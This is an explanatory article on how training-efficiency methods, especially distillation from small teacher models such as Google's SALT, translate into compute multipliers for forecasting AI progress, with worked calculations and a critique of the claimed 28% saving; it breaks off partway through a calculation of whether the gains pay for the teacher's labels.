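# How savings in language-model training, such as using small models as teachers, enter forecasts of AI progress

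## What it means for a training method to save compute

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of numerical weights. Developers set these weights in a long first stage called pre-training, in which the model processes a huge body of text in batches and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each one. Pre-training takes a great deal of computing, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less, through better model designs, better text, and better ways of using the text. One of the more unusual methods uses a small model to help train a large one. Forecasters of AI progress have to decide how much these savings count for, because a method that needs less computing can have much the same effect on what a developer can build as a larger stock of chips.

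### Next-token prediction, loss and perplexity

The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually did. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates the task with the words "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which could plausibly be followed by "blue", "green" or "clear" but not by "refrigerator".

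Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.5 of being the next word, "clear" 0.3 and "green" 0.2. If the next word is "blue", the loss at that position is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it is "green", the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, which is higher because the model gave "green" a lower probability. The loss on a whole text is the average over all its positions.

Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so the two losses above correspond to perplexities of 2 and 5. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain as if it faced five equally likely words. Lower is better for both measures. Lascarides warns in *FNLP lecture 6*, slides for a University of Edinburgh course, that a loss alone does not show whether a model is good, because some texts are easier to predict than others. We can use loss to rank models only if they were tested on the same text. A claim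 of saved compute therefore needs two training runs that reach the same loss on the same test text, or the same score on the same exam, using different amounts of compute.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOPs. In the forward pass, where the model reads a token and makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, explains that this is because the error has to be traced back to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan,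 McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the same estimate of 6N per token.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The forward passes account for a third of this, and they are the only part that a teacher model runs if it only labels text. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a common rule of thumb. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) derived it by finding the mix of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget.

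The 6ND rule is rough but usable. Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The rule omits the part of the work that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues treated that part as small where the model's internal width exceeds a twelfth of that length. At 100,000 tokens the width would have to exceed about 8,300, so 6ND can badly undercount the work of training on very long texts. A FLOP count also doesn't determine how much training costs or how long it takes, because chips run at varying fractions of their top speed.

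### Soft labels, and which way the teaching runs

Ordinary pre-training uses hard labels, which treat the token that occurred as correct and every other token as wrong, even when the text could easily have continued differently. A soft label is a second model's full probability distribution over the next token. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the soft labels of this second model, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method and illustrated it with an example from image recognition. A trained network will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that error is still many times more probable than mistaking it for a carrot, and the hard label "BMW" omits this information.

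Here is the Walden Pond case with a teacher added, where the text continued with "blue":

| | blue | clear | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's soft label | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Student's current prediction | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The student's ordinary loss is −ln 0.4, about 0.916. For the distillation loss, take −ln of the student's probability for each word and weight it by the teacher's probability for that word: 0.5 × 0.916 + 0.3 × 0.916 + 0.2 × 1.609, which comes to 1.055. Training then minimises a mixture:

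**mixed loss = (1 − ω) × ordinary loss + ω × distillation loss**

The weight ω ranges from 0 (ordinary pre-training) to 1 (pure imitation of the teacher). At ω = 0.5, the mixed loss here is about 0.99, and training has the same effect as using a blended label of 0.75 for blue, 0.15 for clear and 0.10 for green. Some papers, including *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (Lu and Liu, 2026), subtract the teacher's own uncertainty from the distillation loss, which would leave 0.025 in this example. The subtracted amount does not depend on the student, so the student's weights change in exactly the same way.

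Soft labels should save compute because the student needs fewer examples to learn the same probabilities. Suppose the student meets this context many times and the teacher's probabilities are right. With hard labels, half of the encounters push the student towards blue and the other half push it away, so only the average over many encounters is correct. The soft label supplies that average every time. Hinton and colleagues had already argued that soft labels carry more information per example and make the adjustments less noisy. In *Two Mathematical Models of Knowledge Distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi (2026) proved a version of this argument for a family of simple statistical models. In these models, distillation and ordinary training arrive at the same solution, but distillation gets close to it sooner. The advantage grows with the randomness of the labels, and text has a lot of such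 randomness. However, the proof assumes that the teacher has more parameters than the student and is already as good as it can be.

Developers usually train a large model and then distil it into a small one, which takes less compute to run for millions of users. This saves compute mostly after training, when the model is in daily use. A small teacher, which has fewer parameters than its student, is meant to reduce the compute needed to train the large model. Developers often already have a suitable small model, either from the previous generation or from early experiments.

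A small teacher's soft labels are less noisy than the raw text, but they are wrong in places, and a student that copies them will copy the mistakes. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024), a Google paper, reports that a small teacher cut training time by about 28%. It also gives an upper bound on the student's error. Raising ω, the weight on the teacher's labels, shrinks one part of the bound by reducing noise but increases another part, which also grows with the distance between the teacher's predictions and the true distribution of text. Whether a weak teacher helps therefore depends on how heavily, and on which text, the student relies on it.

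### From a saving to a multiplier

Capability can be plotted against training compute on a graph where each step to the right means ten times more compute. For any given training method, the line rises to the right. Lu and Liu measured this relationship, with perplexity in place of capability, by training a model of 1.7 billion parameters on different amounts of text. The compute column applies the 6ND rule to their runs, and the loss is the logarithm of their perplexity.

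| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1.0×10²⁰ | 16.8 | 2.82 |
| 30 billion | 3.1×10²⁰ | 13.1 | 2.57 |
| 100 billion | 1.0×10²¹ | 11.2 | 2.42 |
| 300 billion | 3.1×10²¹ | 10.2 | 2.32 |

Returns diminish as training compute grows. A tenfold increase from 10 to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.4, but one from 30 to 300 billion lowers it by only 0.25. This is partly because the model's size stays fixed. An 8-billion-parameter model in the same study reached a perplexity of 9.1 after training on 50 billion tokens, which took 2.4×10²¹ FLOP. That is a lower perplexity than in the last row, reached with less compute.

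Now suppose that a new method reaches a perplexity of 11.2 with half the compute, about 5×10²⁰ FLOP. This moves the whole line on the graph to the left. The horizontal gap between the old and new lines shows the compute saved for the same result, and the vertical gap shows the improvement for the same compute. A developer who still uses 10²¹ FLOP gets the result that previously took 2×10²¹, which is a perplexity of about 10.6 by interpolation in the table. An essay in the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also draws software progress as a leftward shift of the line.

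The size of the shift is the efficiency multiplier, old compute divided by new compute for the same result. If a method saves a fraction s, the new run costs (1 − s) times the old one, and so

**efficiency multiplier = 1 / (1 − s)**

A 28% saving in compute gives a multiplier of 1/0.72, or about 1.4. Savings of 50%, 90% and 95% give multipliers of 2, 10 and 20. Percentages mislead at the high end because the five-point step from 90% to 95% doubles the multiplier.

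Small differences in loss need careful checking because they can correspond to large differences in compute. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Doubling compute therefore lowers loss by only about 3.4%, and a training method equivalent to using 1.4 times as much compute lowers it by about 1.7%. A gain this small can save a sizeable sum of money, but a slightly mistuned baseline can also make a method appear to save compute when it does not.

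Two training runs rarely reach the same result, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for pairs of models in which a smaller one with an improvement beat a larger one without it. If the larger model took ten times the compute, the improvement was worth at least a tenfold increase in compute. The saving may also depend on how much compute is used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the multiplier as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) to match what the old one did with C. If f is constant, one number describes the method. If f changes with C, the gain is scale-dependent, and a multiplier measured in a small experiment may be quite wrong for a large run.

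### Combining several methods

If one method halves the compute and a second cuts the remainder to a third, together they leave a sixth of the original, so their combined multiplier is 2 × 3 = 6. Adding percentage savings overstates the total. Two independent savings of 28% leave 0.72 × 0.72, or about 52%, of the original compute, which is a saving of 48%, not 56%.

The multiplication is correct only if the second method saves the same fraction whether or not the first is in use. Often the second saves less, because both remove some of the same waste. Suppose 50 of every 100 documents in a training set are useless. One filter removes 40 of these, another also removes 40, and 30 are common to both. Each filter alone leaves 60 documents, for a multiplier of 1.67, and multiplying the two gives 2.8. Together they leave 50 documents, so the true multiplier is 2. The savings from soft labels probably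 overlap with those from other techniques that reduce noise in training, such as larger batches.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the effect by returning four components of a modern transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to their older versions. Multiplying the gains they had found for each component separately predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. For the full change from the LSTM, an earlier type of network, to the modern transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. The researchers compare this to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might well run worse than the original Model T because the other parts don't fit the engine. When parts depend on each other like this, swapping them one at a time exaggerates what each contributed.

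The models were very small, and the first result is fragile. Comparing individual training curves, instead of lines fitted across several model sizes, gave 2.7 for the four components together. That is still below 3.55, and a forecaster who multiplies the headline savings of a dozen papers will very likely overestimate the total saving.

### Effective compute

A training run's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2022, a run of 1.2×10²⁰ FLOP has an effective compute of 4.8×10²⁰ FLOP in 2022 terms, which is how much a developer using only 2022 methods would have needed for the same result. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, framed it similarly, as the compute needed to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of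 2018. The figure means little without its base year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on the use of compute in regulation, points out that the figure also depends on the performance measure chosen to equate old and new methods, since a method may save more compute on one measure than on another.

Compute savings matter to forecasters because capability can rise while spending stays flat. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a much later and smaller OpenAI model that took about the same amount of training compute. The later model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Some of that gap may reflect training aimed at such exams, and one pair of models is not enough to establish a rate of progress. But a forecaster who looked only at chip purchases would have predicted no improvement. *Algorithmic progress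 in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose compute never grows would have eight times the effective compute after two years.

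## Reading a claimed saving: the Google experiment with a small teacher

Software progress at that pace combines many separate improvements, and a forecaster usually encounters each one as a percentage in a headline. The 28% saving that Rawat and colleagues reported in October 2024 is a useful example because they published enough detail to recalculate and test the figure. The Decoder's news report, *Google finds new way to train AI models using smaller 'teacher' models*, described a cut in training time of "up to 28 percent" together with better performance. Both claims have a basis in the paper, but how much compute the method saves depends heavily on what counts as the same result.

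### Two stages of training

The researchers call their method SALT, short for small model aided large model training. The large model has 2.8 billion parameters and its teacher has 1.5 billion. Their layers are the same width, but the large model has 92 and the teacher has 44. The researchers trained both on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Each full run took 208,000 steps, and each step processed a batch of about 2.6 million tokens and then adjusted the weights once. That is 545 billion tokens in total, or about 195 per parameter for the large model, roughly ten times the usual rule of thumb. The comparison model was therefore thoroughly trained, which makes a saving harder to achieve than it would be against a partly trained one.

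SALT works like this:

1. Train the small model in the ordinary way for 208,000 steps.
2. Start the large model from scratch. For the first 36,000 steps, run the small model on every batch as well, and train the large one on the mixed loss, with a weight ω of two-thirds on the teacher's soft labels.
3. At step 36,000, switch the teacher off. Train on the ordinary loss for the remaining 172,000 steps.

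The baseline is the same large model trained on the ordinary loss from start to finish. In a third run, the researchers used the teacher for all 208,000 steps.

### Why the teacher has to stop

Soft labels reduce noise because they don't depend on which word happened to occur. With a weight of ω on the teacher, only the remaining 1 − ω of the loss fluctuates with chance, so the variance contributed by the last token of a sequence is multiplied by (1 − ω)². At ω = 2/3, a ninth of that variance is left. (The paper prints the factor as 1 − ω, but squaring the expression in the line before it gives (1 − ω)². The variance falls either way.)

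The price is bias. Suppose that in the Walden Pond example the true probabilities of blue, clear and green are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the teacher gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student's average target for blue is then 1/3 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.7, or about 0.63. More text won't correct this, because the student only gets closer to 0.63. In simplified form, the bound that Rawat and colleagues give for the student's error is

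**student's excess loss ≤ 4M × ω × D + sampling error**

The excess loss is how much the student's loss exceeds that of the best possible model of the same design. M is the largest loss that any single token can incur. D is the average distance between the teacher's probabilities and the true ones, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. In the example, D is 0.2. The sampling error grows with the variance and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of training sequences.

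More data reduces the sampling error but does not change the term with D. A flawed teacher can therefore help a student that has seen little text and hold back one that has seen a lot. The theorem describes models fitted as well as possible to a fixed set of sequences, so applying it to successive stages of one run is an interpretation. The theorem also gives only an upper bound, and nobody could have calculated the 28% or the 36,000 steps from it.

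D also differs between kinds of text. A small model predicts stock phrases almost as well as a large one but does badly on obscure facts, so ideally the student would copy it only on the easy material. SALT relies on earlier findings that neural networks fit easy patterns first, rather than sorting the text for this purpose. In the opening stage the student should mostly learn what the teacher predicts well, and ordinary training takes over before the student starts to copy the teacher's mistakes.

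To check this, the researchers sorted the questions of several tests into thirds by how well the teacher did on them. The table gives the share of correct answers on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and LAMBADA, where the model supplies a missing word in a passage.

| | TriviaQA: easy | medium | hard | LAMBADA: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 36,000, ordinary training | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
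| Step 36,000, with teacher | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Step 208,000, ordinary training | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Step 208,000, teacher throughout | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Step 208,000, SALT | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The TriviaQA columns fit the theory well. At step 36,000, the student with a teacher was ahead of the baseline on easy questions and slightly behind on the others. When the teacher was kept throughout training, the student finished with half the baseline's score on the medium and hard questions. Some of the early lead on easy questions is built in, because "easy" questions are those the teacher answered correctly, and the student was copying the teacher. By the end of training, SALT and the baseline scored almost the same on this test.

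The LAMBADA result is odder because SALT finished well ahead even on the medium and hard thirds, where the teacher got nothing right. Copying the teacher's good answers cannot directly explain that lead, which matters because LAMBADA has a large influence on the headline result.

### Letting the teacher choose the text

In a second variant, SALT-DS, the small model is also used to select the text for the first stage. The researchers want text that is challenging but still learnable, so they score each sequence by the small model's median loss on its tokens, leaving out any token that was not among the model's ten most likely predictions. The first 36,000 training steps use only the highest-scoring sequences.

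In an example sequence of seven tokens, the small model gives the true token a probability of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 in five cases, all within its top ten, and misses the top ten in the other two. The five losses are 0.11, 0.51, 1.20, 2.30 and 3.00, so the score is their median, 1.20. A nursery rhyme would score close to zero because the model would give nearly every word a high probability. In a list of random serial numbers, the hardest tokens drop out, which stops the list from ranking at the top merely because it is unpredictable. The description leaves open how to treat the missed tokens, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose. The prose removes them, while the printed formula sets their loss to zero, which would lower the score in this example to 0.51 and penalise unpredictable text more strongly.

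A model usually has a lower loss on text it has already trained on, which would distort the ranking. The team therefore scored the text with an early version of the small model, saved after 26,000 steps, and chose only from text that this version had not seen. The early version is worse than the finished one, but the method uses only the order of the scores. Other groups select examples with a small model in different ways, for instance by comparing its loss with the loss of the model being trained.

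### The scores

The main measure is the average score on 28 tests of factual recall, reading comprehension, common sense, summarising and simple programming. The model sees one worked example before each question, or three for programming. The loss is measured on a part of the Pile held back from training. The column without LAMBADA is calculated from the published score for each test.

| Training of the 2.8-billion model | Steps | Average, 28 tests | Without LAMBADA | Loss |
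|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (baseline) | 208,000 | 47.32 | 47.74 | 1.868 |
| SALT | 146,000 | 47.86 | 47.75 | |
| SALT | 208,000 | 47.94 | 47.93 | 1.863 |
| SALT-DS | 146,000 | 47.89 | 47.88 | |
| SALT-DS | 208,000 | 48.26 | 48.08 | 1.857 |
| Teacher throughout | 208,000 | 44.39 | 44.88 | 2.071 |

The clearest result comes from the last run, in which the student copied its small teacher throughout training. It scored almost three points below ordinary training, though still above the teacher's 42.56. The loss from misusing the teacher this way is far larger than any of the gains in the table.

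Choosing the text raised the final average from 47.94 to 48.26. At 146,000 steps it made almost no difference, 47.89 against 47.86. It therefore seems to make the model slightly better after a full run, but there is little sign that it saves further compute. Scoring the candidate text also takes extra forward passes, which the 28% does not include.

The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models, training them further on examples of one particular task. After 10,000 steps, the SALT model solved 34.87% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test and the baseline solved 31.84%. On the first round of ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, SALT scored 67.0% and the baseline 63.7%. The differences in summarising were slight. These results are the strongest evidence for SALT, because the team tuned the fine-tuning settings for the baseline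 and left them unchanged for SALT. But the models were compared after equal numbers of steps, so the results show a better model for about the same money and don't directly show how much compute a developer could have saved.

### Where the 28% comes from

SALT passed the baseline's final average at 146,000 steps. Since 146/208 is 0.70, that is 30% fewer steps. The first 36,000 of those steps cost more than usual, because the teacher has to read each batch as well. Rawat and colleagues take a forward pass to be a quarter of the cost of a training step. Their teacher is about half the size of the student, so they count its forward pass as an eighth of a step:

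**146,000 + 36,000 / 8 = 150,500 step equivalents**

**1 − 150,500 / 208,000 = 27.6%, or about 28%**

The efficiency multiplier is 208,000/150,500, or 1.38. The Decoder reports that the model reached its targets in 70% of the usual training time, a figure that counts only training steps. The figure is 72% when the teacher's work is included.

Counting a forward pass as a quarter of a step conflicts with the 6ND rule, which counts it as a third. Under that rule, the teacher's pass takes 1.5/2.8 × 1/3, or 0.18 of a step. The total rises to about 152,400 step equivalents, the saving falls to 26.7% and the multiplier falls to 1.36. However, the team measured a slowdown of 12.0% during the first stage, which is close to their figure of an eighth. One possible reason is that large training runs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recompute them later. This adds a second forward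 pass to every step, so each forward pass is a quarter of the step's compute.

The choice hardly matters here, because the teacher labels text for only a sixth of the run. It would matter more with a larger teacher or a longer first stage. Both calculations leave out the compute used to train the teacher, which is fair only if the developer already has the teacher for some other reason.

### How firm is the match at 146,000 steps?

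The arithmetic is sound, so the claimed saving depends on whether SALT at 146,000 steps matched the baseline at 208,000. SALT was half a point ahead on the 28-test average, but almost all of that lead comes from LAMBADA, where it scored 50.7 against the baseline's 36.2. Without LAMBADA, the two averages are practically equal, at 47.75 and 47.74. SALT scored higher than the baseline on 12 of the 28 tests, lower on 15 and the same on one.

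It would be unfair to drop a method's best test and treat the rest as the true result. If we also drop TriviaQA, where SALT was furthest behind, SALT regains a lead of about 0.15 points. Still, the exercise shows how little separates the two models, and that lead is small compared with the chance variation in these averages.

The researchers' own experiments give an idea of how large that variation is. When they faded the teacher out between steps 32,000 and 36,000 instead of stopping it abruptly, the final average dropped from 47.94 to 47.11, below that of ordinary training. A slightly different way of fading gave 47.75. The team concluded that an abrupt stop is a good choice, but it is hard to see why a change affecting 4,000 of 208,000 steps would lower the average by more than the whole method raises it, and chance seems at least as likely an explanation. The average also rose slightly,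 from 47.40 when the teacher stopped at 20,000 steps to 47.99 when it stopped at 60,000. Without LAMBADA, that rise is smaller, from 47.50 to 47.79, and the baseline's 47.74 falls between the two.

Part of the problem is that some of the tests are small. One, called CB, probably has 56 questions, since every published score on it is a multiple of 1/56. Luck can easily move a score on so few questions by six or seven points, which shifts the 28-test average by about a quarter of a point. CB also accounts for over nine-tenths of another gain in the paper, which seems to show that a better teacher improves the student more. When the teacher was trained for 498,000 steps instead of 208,000, the student's average rose from 47.94 to 48.70, and its CB score rose from 53.6 to 73.2.

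The published tables give the baseline's average only at the end of its run. SALT's average rose by just 0.08 between steps 146,000 and 208,000. If the baseline was as flat over the same stretch, it had already reached about 47.2 at step 146,000. The compute saving depends on how many fewer steps SALT needs to reach the same score as the baseline, and when both curves are nearly flat, a small error in score changes that number greatly. A few tenths of a point either way could turn a 30% saving in steps into none, or into a much larger one. The baseline's scores at, say, 120,000, 146,000 and 180,000 steps would make the saving much easier to estimate.

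The SALT model might well have scored higher at 146,000 steps if its run had been planned to end there. All the runs gradually lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, until step 208,000. Models usually improve as the rate comes down, and the 146,000-step model was taken partway through that decline.

### The same runs measured by loss

Held-out loss is a much steadier measure because it averages over a very large number of tokens. The gain almost disappears by this measure. SALT finished with a loss of 1.863 and the baseline with 1.868, a difference of 0.27%.

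We can roughly convert this difference in loss into compute in two ways. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, lowering loss by 0.27% takes about 5% more compute. We can also use the baseline's own training record, in which loss fell from 2.011 at step 36,000 to 1.868 at step 208,000. At that average rate per proportional increase in steps, lowering loss by another 0.005 would take about 6% more steps. Subtracting the 2% that the teacher's labelling added to the compute for the full SALT run leaves a net saving of 3 to 4%.

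| Yardstick | Saving | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the same 28-test average | 30% | 1.42 |
| The same, with the teacher's labelling at 1/8 of a step | 28% | 1.38 |
| The same, with the labelling counted by the 6ND rule | 27% | 1.36 |
| Final loss, with the labelling | 3–4% | 1.03–1.04 |

Both conversions are approximate, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted other models on other text, and loss doesn't fall at a steady rate through a run. But these errors are too small to explain the discrepancy. A method with a true multiplier of 1.38 on loss should have lowered it by about 0.03, six times as much as SALT did. Even SALT-DS, which reached a loss of 1.857, achieved only about a third of that 0.03 reduction.

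Accuracy and loss already gave conflicting results at the end of the first stage. At step 36,000, the student with a teacher predicted the next token correctly 57.21% of the time, against 56.68% for ordinary training, but its loss was much worse, at 2.160 against 2.011, because it put less probability on the true token. At that point, the teacher had saved compute if judged by accuracy but wasted a good deal if judged by loss. The 172,000 steps of ordinary training that followed closed the gap in loss and put the student only just ahead of the baseline.

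SALT may still have helped in ways that loss doesn't capture. Most tokens in a large body of text are irrelevant to whether a model can solve a mathematics problem, and the fine-tuning results suggest a benefit larger than 0.27%. But those results come from single runs, and loss is the more reliable measurement. A forecaster who models progress with loss should enter a multiplier of about 1.04 for this experiment, while one who uses benchmark averages can start from 1.38, with an error range that includes 1.

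### A repeat by another group

Google's entry for the paper still describes only the 2.8-billion and 1.5-billion models and mentions no larger run. The closest thing to an independent check is *Late-to-Early Training* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at ByteDance and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). They tested their own method, in which the early layers of a large model learn to imitate the internal activity of a small one, and ran SALT without data selection for comparison. They also used the Pile, but only about 20 billion tokens of it, with teachers from the publicly released SmolLM family.

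| Average over nine tests | Ordinary | SALT | Teacher throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, teacher of 135 million | 41.6 | 42.9 | 41.4 |
| 7 billion parameters, teacher of 1.7 billion | 43.3 | 44.7 | 42.2 |

As in Google's experiment, the student does better than with ordinary training if the teacher stops early, and worse if the teacher stays to the end. LAMBADA contributes little this time, with gains of 0.4 and 1.9 points. The largest contribution comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the baselines scored 47.9 and 51.4, about what guessing would give. Without BoolQ, the average gains fall from 1.3 and 1.4 points to about 0.8 and 0.9, but SALT was still ahead on most of the remaining tests at both sizes. Zhao and colleagues had no reason to favor a competing method, so their result is decent evidence that the effect is real.

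It is weaker evidence for the size of the saving. The published scores for SALT are from the end of training, so they do not show how many steps SALT could have skipped. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on 14 tokens per parameter and the 7-billion-parameter model on 3, compared with 195 in Google's run. If a small teacher helps mainly at the beginning of training, its benefit will look largest in runs this short. The SmolLM teachers were also trained on much more text than the students, so some of the gain may come from that text rather than from the soft labels themselves.

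Zhao and colleagues object that Google's student was only 1.87 times as large as its teacher, so the teacher still took up a lot of memory. The narrow gap is also a problem for forecasters, because a developer training a much larger model may have only a relatively tiny one available as a teacher. Lu and Liu have since tried a wider range of teachers.

Google's experiment also tested only one run length, so it doesn't show whether SALT saves a fixed percentage of training steps or a fixed number. The claimed saving is about 57,000 steps. If the teacher gives a one-time head start of that size, a run ten times as long would save less than 3%, unless a longer first stage increased the head start in proportion.

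## Testing the saving with other teachers and with the teacher's cost included

Google's researchers tried only one size of teacher, a little over half as large as the student, so their experiment can't show how the saving depends on the teacher's size. To find out, Lu and Liu, at Princeton University, trained 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7, 1.7, 3.8 or 8 billion parameters, and each size was trained on six amounts of text, from 10 to 300 billion tokens. Each teacher then taught a student of 1.7 billion parameters for 50 billion tokens, about 29 per parameter. All the text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

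Unlike in SALT, the student learns from the teacher throughout training, and the weight ω on the teacher's soft labels stays constant. The researchers trained the student six times with each teacher, setting ω to 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and they report the best result on each measure.

### Where a small teacher helps and where it hurts

The baseline is the same student trained in the ordinary way on the same text in the same order. In-domain perplexity is measured on FineWeb-Edu pages that no model trained on. Out-of-distribution perplexity is an average over 11 other collections, including news, court cases, computer code and mathematics. Downstream accuracy is an average over 15 multiple-choice exams. The table gives the percentage improvement over the baseline for eight of the 24 teachers. A minus sign means the teacher made the student worse.

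| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's training text | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-distribution perplexity | Downstream accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 10 billion tokens | −2.9 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 billion | 50 billion | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 0.7 billion | 300 billion | +0.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 50 billion | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 300 billion | +3.3 | +7.6 | +4.3 |
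| 8 billion | 30 billion | +3.2 | +5.4 | +4.3 |
| 8 billion | 100 billion | +4.2 | +8.9 | +3.2 |
| 8 billion | 300 billion | +4.0 | +7.2 | +2.8 |

A teacher with fewer parameters than its student can help if it has been trained on enough text. The gains are largest on text unlike the student's training data and smallest on text similar to it. Similarly, in Google's experiment, benchmark scores improved while loss on held-out text from the Pile barely changed.

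The out-of-distribution average needs the same scrutiny as Google's 28-test average. With the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 50 billion tokens, two collections of code and one of mathematics supply nearly four-fifths of the gain. The other eight collections improve by about 0.5% on average. A developer whose training text already includes plenty of code and mathematics might gain much less.

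The exam results are the noisiest. Lu and Liu trained two models of 3.8 billion parameters by the same recipe with different random seeds, one as a teacher and one as a baseline, and their average scores were 42.9% and 42.2%. This relative difference of 1.7%, due to chance alone, is larger than any exam gain from a 0.7-billion-parameter teacher. Reporting the best of six runs also inflates the gains, because the best score is partly due to luck.

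A developer also has to choose one value of ω for every measure. For the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher trained on 300 billion tokens, the 0.9% in-domain gain requires ω = 0.2, while the 4.4% out-of-distribution gain requires ω = 0.6. The single ω with the best average over all 27 tests was 0.6, which made in-domain perplexity 0.3% worse than with ordinary training.

Small teachers make the student model worse when it trains on soft labels alone (ω = 1). The same well-trained 0.7-billion-parameter teacher made in-domain perplexity 7% worse, and the version trained on 10 billion tokens made it 69% worse.

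### Larger students and longer runs

Frontier developers train models much larger than 1.7 billion parameters, so it matters whether the saving holds as the student gets larger than its teacher. The results below are for a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, with teacher and student each trained on 50 billion tokens.

| Student's parameters | In-domain perplexity | Out-of-distribution perplexity | Downstream accuracy |
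|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | +0.1 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| 1.7 billion | −0.3 | +1.6 | +0.7 |
| 3.8 billion | −1.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | −3.2 | +1.4 | −0.3 |

The in-domain damage grows steadily with the student's size. For the largest student, perplexity is 3.2% worse, roughly the effect of removing a sixth of the training text. But the best ω for that student was 0.2, the lowest value the researchers tried. A weight of 0.05 might have done no harm, and stopping the teacher early, as SALT does, might also have avoided it.

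The training records give some support for stopping the teacher early. With every teacher, a higher ω made the loss fall faster at the start of training, but with a weak teacher, the runs with a high ω finished with a higher loss. Lu and Liu did not test stopping the teacher partway, so their results are a better guide to the choice of teacher than to SALT itself.

The researchers also measured which tokens benefit, sorting them by the baseline model's uncertainty about the next token. Perplexity improved by at most about 1% where that uncertainty was very low, and by 4 to 12% where it was highest. This fits the idea that soft labels work by removing noise, because the token that happens to occur is a poor guide when many continuations are possible. The result is also compatible with Google's explanation, in which a small teacher is useful on easy text. A small model can estimate how often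 a sentence about Walden Pond would continue with "blue", "clear" or "green", even though nobody can know which word comes next.

They also tested whether the true token was among a model's ten most likely predictions. It was for both the teacher and the baseline on about 68% of tokens. On 2 to 5% of tokens, only the teacher succeeded, and the student's perplexity there improved by 30 to 40%. On another 2 to 4%, only the baseline succeeded, and the student's perplexity there was 55 to 65% worse. Part of this contrast is an artefact, since any second model will look worse on tokens chosen because the first one got them right. Still, the contrast shows why a mixed loss is safer than pure imitation when the teacher is often wrong.

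### Do the gains pay for the labels?

None of these percentages includes the cost of running the teacher. To compare the two, we can convert each gain into the extra text that ordinary training would need to match it. The 1.7-billion model has an in-domain perplexity of 13.1 after 30 billion tokens of ordinary training and 11.5 after 80 billion. If perplexity falls as a power of the number of tokens over that range, the exponent is

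**ln(13.1 / 11.5) / ln(80 / 30) = 0.133**

Lowering perplexity by 1% then takes about 1.08 times as many tokens (1.0101^(1/0.133)), so the 1% gain from the same-size teacher is worth roughly 8% more text. The estimate is 7% using only the range from 30 to 50 billion tokens, and 10% using only the range from 50 to 80 billion.

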